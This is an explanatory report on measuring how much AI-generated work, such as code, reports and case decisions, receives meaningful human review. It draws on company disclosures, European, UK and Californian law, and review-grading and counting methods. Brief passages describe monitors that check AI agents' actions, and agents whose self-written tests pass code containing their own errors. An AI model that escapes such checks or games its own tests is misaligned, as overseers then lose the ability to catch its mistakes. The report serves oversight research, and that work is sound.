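# Reporting How Much AI-Generated Work Received Meaningful Human Review

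## What would the figure tell us that companies do not already report?

Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to write software, draft reports or decide cases increasingly publish how much of that work the AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reported that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its new code as of May 2026. Companies rarely publish what proportion of the AI's work a person properly checked before anyone relied on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reviewed what the frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced models) disclose about automating their own research. It found no published measure of whether staff understand what is produced by their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own.

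The review share is the proportion of AI outputs, in a stated period and category, that received meaningful review. An AI output is a unit of work that an AI system produced wholly or mainly, such as a code change, a report, an analysis or a decision on a case. A review is meaningful if the person doing it has the competence, information, time and authority to find and correct errors, and uses them. If a bank's AI system drafts 1,000 credit assessments in March and analysts meaningfully review 400 of them, the review share for credit assessments that month is 40%.

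Software development produces unusually good records of who approved what. Programmers propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request. Colleagues can read it, comment on it and request corrections before someone merges it into the shared code. The platform usually logs who approved the change. That log entry is a recorded approval, which means a sign-off by a named person, whether they spent an hour reading carefully or only glanced at the title. A recorded approval without meaningful review is a nominal review. In automated review, software or another AI system checks the output and no person examines it. Anthropic, for instance, has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can merge.

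### The figures that companies publish

Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits. The later figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged into production that the company's tracking can attribute to Claude. Anthropic regards it as conservative. The tracking has gaps, and some of the remaining lines were written by other automatic tools, not by people. Company leaders had given estimates of 90% or more, but those included scripts and experimental code.

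Anthropic gave a newer figure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October ahead of a planned share sale. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT put the figure in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). "Contributions" may not mean the same as merged production lines, so the two figures do not establish a ten-point rise over the summer.

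Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) gives the figure for the previous autumn as 50%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of 80% in an interview that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Shares this high are probably not typical of software in general. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude Code's share of all public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, a large code-hosting site, at 4.5%, though Claude Code is one of several such tools.

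OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports activity. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent runtime had been below total human labour. The ratio measures time, not finished work, so an agent that spends a night on a failed approach adds to it. It does give some idea of how much work reviewers would face. If OpenAI's researchers spent a quarter of their day checking what agents had done, they would have a little under five minutes for each hour of agent runtime.

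Anthropic has a similar problem. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read them, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

### Where the published figures come close to review

Google's figure is the only one of these authorship figures that mentions a human check, and that check is a recorded approval. If Google's engineers have to approve every change before it merges, "approved by engineers" adds nothing to "merged". Nobody outside the company can tell from the figure how many of the approvals followed a real examination.

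OpenAI publishes how often people intervened while agents worked. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is evidence of human attention, but it does not show how carefully people reviewed the work. A researcher may intervene after reading the code closely or because the program crashed, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that the intervention rate does not distinguish between these cases. Tasks without an intervention are also ambiguous, because a person may have read the result carefully and found nothing to correct.

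Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, comes closest to providing a review figure. One of its three measures covers the oversight of agents on the company's own systems. Park (2026), in the Korean-language summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that in August a monitor checked 100% of agents' actions, the company's controls blocked 0.002% of them, and people carried out about 50 reviews a week. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the most heavily used internal platform alone. If each of those agents took one action a week, 50 human reviews would reach one action in 600. Working agents take far more than one action a week, so the share reviewed would be much smaller.

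The monitoring exists to catch agents that do something they should not, such as interfering with a system, so that fraction of a percent does not measure the share of work that people review. An action can be harmless in that sense and still be a step in a wrong analysis, and an engineer may check the finished analysis without any of this appearing in the monitoring figures. The 100% coverage also does not show how much the monitor catches. Park lists the detection rate for known misbehaviour among the things that outsiders would need to verify the measure.

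Another of the September measures is how autonomously Claude does Anthropic's AI research and development. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, which on Anthropic's scale means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. But as Bodkin and colleagues note, that role does not require the human to understand what they approve.

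### What the review share would add

Some simple arithmetic shows why authorship figures cannot stand in for the missing number. Let *a* be the share of an organisation's work that AI produces and *r* the review share. The part of all its work that AI produced and nobody meaningfully reviewed is then

*a* × (1 − *r*).

Take two companies that both report *a* = 80%. If the first has a review share of 90%, unreviewed AI work makes up 8% of everything it produces. If the second has a review share of 30%, the proportion is 56%. Their published authorship figures are identical. At the first company, a rise in AI authorship from 80% to 90% would move the unreviewed part only from 8% to 9%, provided that reviewers kept pace. (The sum works only if both shares count the same units. A percentage of lines and a percentage of pull requests do not multiply.)

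Approval logs, which most software teams already have, are not a reliable source for *r*, because people can approve work without checking it. This happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. In early 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and put the court decisions it supplied into a submission. Several did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the document. Under US federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into what the filing contains, but LoDuca had read it only for flow and grammar and had looked up none of the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find some of them, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The two lawyers at first stood by the cases,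 and in June 2023 Castel fined them and their firm $5,000.

A count of signatures would have recorded this filing as checked. LoDuca was qualified, and he signed it under a legal duty and at the risk of a penalty. He had the competence and authority to catch the invented cases, and a search in a legal database would have exposed them quickly. He did not run one, which makes this a nominal review. The signed document looked the same as a filing whose signatory had looked up every citation, and the difference was discovered only because someone on the other side tried to find the cases.

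Most AI outputs, unlike court filings, have no opposing lawyer to check them. If one engineer approves a pull request without reading it, it will usually merge without anyone else checking its contents. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One person's remark doesn't show how common this is, and the review rates that Bodkin and colleagues measured come from open-source projects, whose records are public.

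### Who might want it, and what they would need to learn

Managers have the most immediate use for a review share. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review and has an interest in such findings. Anthropic describes the same bottleneck and has the same interest, since it also sells automated code review. A company-wide annual average could hide a team that has stopped reading the AI's changes, so managers would need the share broken down by team and kind of work, soon enough to move reviewers or slow the agents down.

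Many managers could not produce the figure today. Only 14% of those surveyed said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. An organisation without such standards would first have to decide what counts as a review.

A client who pays a consultancy for a market study wants to know whether a competent person checked that study, and the firm's average review rate across all its clients is weak evidence of that. For a continuing service such as payroll software, the share of that product's AI-generated work that received meaningful review over time is more useful. The customer might also ask who did the reviewing, since a log entry can look the same whether the reviewer was a specialist or a trainee with a long queue.

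Averages suit insurers better, because an insurer that covers professional mistakes prices a whole pool of firms. It would need every policyholder to use the same definition, and evidence that firms with a higher review share make fewer or cheaper claims. It would also need to know which work went unreviewed, because leaving a tenth of a firm's marketing copy unread carries a different risk from leaving a tenth of its structural calculations unread.

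Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published metrics include a review share, meaning the share of AI-generated work that received meaningful human review. Regulators would need to be able to verify this figure themselves or have someone they trust do it. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor its published metrics, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Verifying a review share would require similar access, because the evidence is in internal logs and in what reviewers actually did. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic has also called for governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. OpenAI thinks AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

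The public's interest is the broadest and the hardest to define. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's aim to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Most readers outside the labs presumably want to know whether people still understand the systems that AI is helping to build and could correct them if something went wrong. A percentage would help answer that only alongside a plain account of what the reviewers did. Someone whose benefit claim an AI system turned down would want to know whether anyone had reviewed that decision, which a review share of 60% for the agency's decisions would not show.

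## What counts as meaningful review?

Under European data protection law, a decision about a person can be unlawful if no human took a real part in it, so regulators and judges have for years had to define what counts as a real part. Their tests apply to decisions such as refusing a loan or closing a driver's account, not to pull requests or market studies, but most of what they require of a caseworker makes sense for an engineer too.

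### The European rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the exceptions, which allow such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

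Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human involvement can take a decision outside its scope. The article does not specify how much involvement that takes, but the EU's national data protection authorities addressed the question in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Involvement must be more than symbolic. As *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines, it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies a computer's profiles without influencing the result does not count. Under the guidelines, organisations should record how far people are involved and at what stage.

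The guidelines are only the authorities' reading of the law, and courts do not have to follow them. The authorities read Article 22 as an outright prohibition rather than a right that each person has to invoke. Rijo notes that the European Commission has since tried to change that.

### What the Amsterdam courts wanted to see

Uber's software flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company closed their accounts. The drivers argued that a machine had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialised team investigated every fraud signal, and that two members had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this process showed "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

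On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for three of the four drivers. Uber had instructed the team in its protocols to look at facts beyond what the software supplied. But according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company did not explain how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that Uber had also not made clear "the qualifications and level of knowledge" of the employees. The court concluded that the human part was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible enough.

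Both courts considered the same review process, but the District Court relied on Uber's description of it, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what had happened in each case. A review share based on Uber's written procedures would have counted all four deactivations as reviewed, while one based on the Court of Appeal's approach would have counted only one. Even in that case, the interview shows that somebody spoke to the driver, but not that the interviewer could tell a false fraud signal from a true one. Missing evidence also does not prove that no review took place. Uber maintained that people had made the decisions, and said that the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

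In two linked judgments on the same day, the appeal court ruled on drivers' requests for information from Uber and from Ola, another ride-hailing company. It ordered Ola to disclose how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions. Ola had lost on a similar point in 2021, in what van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) described as the first Dutch ruling to recognise a right to have the logic of a fully automated decision explained. The court observed that Uber's pricing system applied to every passenger a driver carried, so each fare was a decision with financial consequences. Nobody could examine that many decisions one by one, so an honest figure for the share reviewed would be close to zero.

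Metikoš also criticises these judgments for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A company that can show meaningful review therefore does not owe the driver an explanation under that provision. Metikoš prefers the broader reading of the Austrian regulator, which granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch reading gives companies a reason to overstate how much their reviewers do.

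In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which had forwarded the drivers' complaint, gives the ground for the fine as the "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. As of 8 October, Uber had appealed and there was no final court decision, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Because the authority found no human involvement, the case gives little guidance on how much would have been enough.

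### When a person signs but the score decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks use the scores but make the final decision on each loan, so SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions itself. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan.

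The judgment prevents an organisation from escaping Article 22 just by placing an employee between the score and the customer. Suppose a loan officer has full authority to depart from the score but refuses every applicant who scores below a cutoff. The officer's name is on the decision, but nobody has examined the score that produced it. The court did not say how often decisions must agree with the score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also agree with it nearly all the time.

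SCHUFA also raises the question of which unit an organisation should count when calculating a review share. A bank could report that its staff reviewed 100% of loan refusals even though nobody had looked into how any of the scores came about.

### The United Kingdom after February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under the new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. UK organisations can now take most solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards,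 with tighter limits for decisions involving sensitive information such as health data.

The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can clarify it through regulations, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. The most detailed account comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In a draft dated 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists what a human should do or have:

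- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The draft says these criteria should apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have had no meaningful human involvement. If an agency's staff properly examine 50 out of 1,000 benefit decisions, the review share is 5%, however good the sampling. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) would class much of this sampling as "systemic oversight", in which people watch many outputs in order to repair the system. That may prevent future mistakes, but it does not correct any mistakes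 in the other 950 decisions.

The human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. For example, the ICO says a bank's decisions lack meaningful involvement if it sets credit limits automatically and looks at a case only when the customer challenges it. Review after a complaint is still common in law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found a right to human intervention in 12 of 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions. An organisation could usefully publish how often people invoke that right, but as a separate figure.

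Another example in the draft is more lenient. An employer's clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO does not say whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation or checked that the clock was working. In Amsterdam, Uber had described a more elaborate procedure but still lost because it lacked evidence that its staff had followed the procedure in a way that made any difference.

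Under the draft, organisations should also record how the human was involved. The draft is not final, and on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents for that code until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). So in late 2026 the statutory test was in force, but the five criteria were only the regulator's proposed reading of it. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

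### California and the EU AI Act

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. The state approved them that September, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer with that authority who skips the analysis therefore doesn't meet the definition. The definition is shorter than the ICO's list and firmer, because it is part of the binding rules.

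Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires those who build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

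*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) states that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, the date in the Act as originally adopted. That date needs checking against the current text, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties, to as late as December 2027 for credit and benefits systems.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 22 of the GDPR as concerning whether a human was present in the chain of decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as concerning whether the oversight is effective. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case without exercising judgement is present but provides no effective oversight. A person who watches a running system and steps in when needed might protect people better. However, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, in light of SCHUFA, that an organisation could meet the AI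 Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

### The elements the tests share

Five elements recur in these laws and guidelines, although not every text has all of them.

| Element | EU guidelines on Article 22 | ICO draft | California | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained and qualified to understand the system | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Competence and training; aware of automation bias |
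| Access to the evidence | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Output and other relevant information | Able to interpret the output correctly |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | No minimum | No minimum; "necessary support" |
| Authority | Can change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Can make or change it | Can disregard, reverse or stop |
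| Actual use | Real influence on the result | Criteria applied to every decision | Must review and analyse | Design must make oversight effective |

The texts are weakest on time. The ICO is strict about when a review happens, and LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London local government body and a law firm on human review, says that review should be timely as well as meaningful and competent. None of the texts says how long a reviewer needs. A fixed minimum would make little sense across different kinds of work, but leaving out the length of a review is a serious omission. A caseworker who confirms 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is too little if the file takes ten minutes to read, whatever the caseworker's training or authority.

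Reviewers can properly use their authority without overruling the AI, for example by examining a correct recommendation and accepting it. This makes actual use of that authority hard to prove from a recorded approval alone.

### What the records can show

Most organisations can document competence and authority fairly well. Personnel files record qualifications and training, and system permissions show who can change a result. But these records are weak evidence about any particular review. A qualified accountant may know nothing about the tax rule at issue, and an employee with permission to override the system may have learned that managers dislike overrides. In 2019 the ICO said that reviewers must be confident they will not suffer for overriding the AI (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Anonymous staff surveys might show whether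 reviewers have that confidence, which approval logs would not record.

If a system logs which documents a reviewer opened, those logs can be used to check whether the reviewer accessed the evidence. Timestamps give only an upper limit on how long the reviewer spent examining it, so they are much better for identifying nominal reviews than for confirming meaningful ones. A reviewer who approved a 600-line code change eleven seconds after opening it did not examine it properly in that time, but a reviewer who kept the page open for forty minutes may have been doing something else.

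Records of disagreement are more informative, within limits. The ICO's 2019 position was that if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. How suspicious routine agreement is depends on how often the system errs. Suppose independent checks show that a system is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer approves 500 in a row unchanged. The chance that all 500 were correct is 0.98 to the power of 500, or roughly 1 in 24,000, so the reviewer almost certainly let errors through. If the system were wrong once in 10,000 cases, 500 straight approvals would be unremarkable. The calculation requires an error rate measured independently of the reviewer.

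*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether the system did anything to slow the reviewer down, and whether and why the human agreed. Asking for reasons improves the record, particularly if the reviewer has to mention something specific to the case. But reviewers can paste in a standard sentence or have an AI system write one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* calls it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. That seems right for any single approval, but review is easier to judge across many approvals, because independent assessors can re-examine a random sample or question the reviewers about it.

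*Unequal Uncertainty* also describes an arrangement that could distort the count. People decide the system's uncertain cases unaided and rubber-stamp its confident predictions. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims this way, with caseworkers deciding 200 themselves and rubber-stamping the other 800. The AI produced only those 800 decisions, so the share of its work that received meaningful review is zero. If the agency reported that people properly considered 20% of claims, it would be counting the caseworkers' own decisions, not AI outputs they had reviewed.

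### Testing, reading and understanding

Academic writers use various terms to distinguish ceremonial, formal or rubber-stamp involvement from substantive or effective oversight, but they often don't say what makes a review substantive. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who reviewed 122 studies of accountability for systems built on large language models, found that the literature commonly invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That standard is sensible for a whole system, but people can't use it to classify a single approval on the day someone gives it.

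In software, the practical disagreement is over whether a reviewer has to understand the code or can rely on testing it. If an AI agent rewrites the part of an online shop that retries failed card payments, an engineer who favours testing would say that customers are affected by what the program does, so the reviewer should run it under many conditions and need not study each line. Tests are also repeatable, while a person reading a long change may tire halfway through. This view becomes more attractive as the volume of code grows, and an engineer who barely looks at raw code, like Selsam at OpenAI, has few other ways to check it.

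Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. The problem is worse if the agent also wrote the tests, because the code and the tests may then share the same misunderstanding of the task. If the agent believed that a dropped connection always means the payment failed, its code will charge the card again, and its tests will pass when it does. If the engineer signs off after seeing only that the agent's tests passed, the review was automated.

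Reading can catch problems that nobody tested for, such as a line of code that writes card numbers to a log file. But rereading the filing in *Mata v. Avianca* would not have exposed its invented cases, because a reviewer had to look them up to find out that they didn't exist.

The strictest view is that the person responsible must understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose comprehension audits of AI companies' staff, worry that people could keep approving research they no longer understand. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that a program depends on a theory in its programmers' heads of how the code relates to the world and why it is written as it is. People who lack that theory can still change the program, but they tend to damage it. Gaube and colleagues say that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough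 control to act.

The objection that requiring reviewers to understand code completely would put the review share near zero everywhere, including in places with good safety records, has some merit. Nobody understands the whole of a large system, and engineers approved colleagues' code on partial understanding long before AI wrote any of it. But when a human colleague wrote the code, at least one person could usually explain it. If an agent wrote it and the reviewer cannot explain it, possibly nobody can.

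When a decision is about a person, someone has to look at that person's own evidence. An agency can test its system on a thousand old claims and find that it errs in 3% of them, but that doesn't show whether it erred on today's claim. In its draft, the ICO asks reviewers to understand the system in general and to consider the facts of the particular case. It does not require them to reconstruct how the model reached its result, which nobody could do for many current systems.

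A workable way to decide what counts as meaningful review is to ask which errors would matter and what it would take to find them. For a script that renames image files, running it on a copy of the folder is probably enough. For payment code, a reviewer who can't explain what prevents a double charge can't reliably tell whether the code prevents one.

### From "opened" to "independently reproduced"

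The right depth of review varies, so a yes-or-no label loses a good deal of information. The scale below has five grades and is applied to the payment code and to an AI system's recommendation to refuse a housing benefit claim because the claimant's income is too high.

| Grade | Code change: retrying failed card payments | Recommendation: refuse housing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | An engineer opens the pull request and approves it. | A caseworker opens the recommendation and confirms it. |
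| Read | The engineer reads the description and every changed line. | The caseworker reads the recommendation, its reasons and the claim form. |
| Checked | The engineer simulates a connection that drops after the bank has taken the money, and looks for a second charge. | The caseworker compares the income figure with payslips and finds that it includes a one-off payment of back wages. |
| Understood | The engineer can explain what prevents a second charge and when that protection would fail. | The caseworker can explain which rule applies, whether back wages count under it and what would change the result. |
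| Independently reproduced | Another engineer writes the routine from the specification without seeing the AI's version, then compares how the two behave. | Another caseworker decides the claim from the file without seeing the recommendation, then compares the results. |

The grades measure only how thoroughly the reviewer examined the work. Meaningful review also requires competence, time and authority. A trainee who redoes the benefit decision perfectly but cannot stop the refusal from going out has not carried out a meaningful review, because any error the trainee found would stand.

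"Opened" is a nominal review. "Read" will usually fall short too, since a reviewer who looks only at the recommendation and the form can't see the mistake in the benefit case. Meaningful review therefore starts at "checked", where the reviewer compares the output with something outside it. For a high-risk tier, where an undetected error could do serious harm, "understood" is a better minimum. Both examples belong in that tier, because one error could take money from thousands of customers and the other could make someone lose their home.

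Independent reproduction takes too much labour for routine use, since it uses up most of what the AI saved. A mismatch between the original and the reproduction is also a reason to investigate, not proof of an error, because two competent caseworkers can disagree about a claim that involves discretion, and two correct programs can behave differently where the specification leaves the behaviour open.

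The grades also differ in how much evidence they leave, and a higher grade doesn't always leave more. Opening a file creates a log entry, but reading it closely may add nothing to that entry. Checking tends to leave traces, such as a test run or a note against a payslip. Understanding leaves hardly any evidence unless somebody asks the reviewer to explain the work. Reproduction is the easiest to prove because it leaves a second program or decision on file.

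An organisation that adopts such a scale has to publish the lowest grade it counts as meaningful review. Suppose engineers open all 1,000 of a month's AI-written pull requests, read 700, check 300 and understand 120. The reported review rate could be 100%, 70%, 30% or 12%, depending on the grade chosen.

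## How could an organisation calculate the share?

Once an organisation has decided the lowest grade of review it will count, it needs a list of its AI outputs for the period, a record of which ones somebody approved, and an estimate of how many approvals followed a meaningful review. The approvals are usually on file. Drawing up the list takes judgement, and somebody has to examine a sample of the approved work to make the estimate.

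### Counting items or lines

The most practical unit is the smallest piece of work that a person can accept or reject on its own, such as a pull request, a report or a decision on one claim, because approval logs already record work this way. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that use a much larger unit, the "contribution". This is a piece of research work with a single purpose, such as a change to how a model is trained, and it can include hundreds of agent runs and many pull requests. A unit that large suits an oral examination to find out whether anyone understands the whole, but it is too coarse for a percentage, since one contribution can contain some code that an engineer checked and some that nobody opened.

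Counting items gives a one-line correction the same weight as a thousand-line rewrite. Suppose agents submit 100 pull requests in a week, 90 of them 20 lines long and 10 of them 1,000 lines long, and engineers meaningfully review only the 90 short ones. The review share is 90% by item and 15% by line. The difference matters more as changes get longer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of significant code in each change that people merged at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year. To keep the same share by item, reviewers would have had to read about twice as much code per change.

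Counting by line also has problems. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. If an agent adds 5,000 lines of test data and an engineer properly checks them in ten minutes, the share of lines reviewed rises considerably after very little review. Some work, such as a decision on a benefit claim, has no lines to count. Items are therefore the better choice for the main figure, with lines as a second figure for software.

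### Working out which outputs AI made

Programmers usually trace a line of code with git blame, which shows the revision that last changed the line and who submitted it. It does not show whether a person, an AI system or both wrote the change, as the software consultancy Thoughtworks notes in *Agent Trace* (2026). Cursor's draft standard, also called *Agent Trace* (2026), would add records that each label a range of lines in a file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A record can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. If an agent writes a script that generates the code, the standard still attributes the code to the agent.

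The draft leaves open where to store these records and what should happen to them when programmers merge or rewrite a project's history, a point at which labels could easily be lost. It also has no dedicated field for whether anyone reviewed the lines, so an organisation would have to join the labels to its approval log. In April, Thoughtworks described software teams' interest as early.

Mixed authorship can also distort the share. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 reports. Analysts check 300 of them closely and rewrite most of the text. They meaningfully review 200 of the other 700 but change little. The review share is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. But if the organisation classifies each report by who wrote most of the final text, the 300 rewritten reports count as human work and drop out of the calculation, so the most thorough reviews lower the share to 200 out of 700, or 29%. The organisation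 can avoid this by classifying each report by the version that the AI system first handed over, provided that somebody keeps that version.

Some AI use leaves no trace, for example when an engineer copies code from a chat window. Bodkin and colleagues found traceable AI use in 17% of the open-source pull requests they studied by mid-2026, and they treat that as a minimum. An organisation can at least publish how many outputs it could not classify. For example, it might know of 10,000 AI outputs, 4,800 of them meaningfully reviewed, and have another 1,000 outputs of unknown origin that nobody reviewed. Its share would be 48% without the unknowns and 44% if AI made all of them.

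The count should also exclude automated work that doesn't involve AI. Meta, for example, runs some bulk edits through programs that apply a fixed rule without a language model, and engineers approve the rule once for all the changes it makes. A company that counted everything submitted by a bot account would mix such edits with changes that an AI system wrote afresh each time.

### Setting the period and the risk tiers

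The simplest rule is to assign each output to the month in which people began to rely on it, for example when the code merged or the decision letter went out, and to count only reviews done before that point. Meta lets engineers ship certain low-risk changes immediately and have a colleague review them afterwards, and those later reviews need a separate line in the report. Researchers working from old records can use a fixed window instead. Bodkin and colleagues counted only reviews made within eight weeks of submission, which stops older pull requests from looking better reviewed just because they have had longer to collect reviews.

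This count excludes outputs that reviewers reject, although someone may have examined them very carefully. An organisation should publish the number of rejections separately, or its figures will leave out some of its best reviewing.

An organisation needs to set risk tiers before anyone reviews the work, and should base them on the harm that an undetected error could do. Meta's Diff Risk Score is a model that instead predicts how likely a change is to cause trouble, mainly a failure in a live service. The company expresses the result as a percentile, so a team can let the safest 20% or 50% of changes qualify for automatic approval. But a percentile only ranks changes against each other. If all changes become riskier and Meta recalculates the percentile from current ones, half will still be in the safest half. Thresholds also differ between parts of the company, and one organisation within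 Meta effectively bypasses the score for changes that bots write. A published tier should therefore have a description, such as "code that handles payments", that means the same thing from year to year and from team to team.

### What the records of a review show

An approval log records a name, a time and usually the version of the work. The version matters because an agent may change the work after a reviewer has approved it. Unless the approval then lapses, the merged version is one that nobody approved.

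The organisation also needs to check who the reviewer was. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing of AI-written pull requests, while people were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. Bodkin and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed only if a human other than its author gave it a formal review. That rule works less well when the agent has its own account, because the log names the agent as the author, and the engineer who wrote its instructions can then approve the result and count as an independent reviewer.

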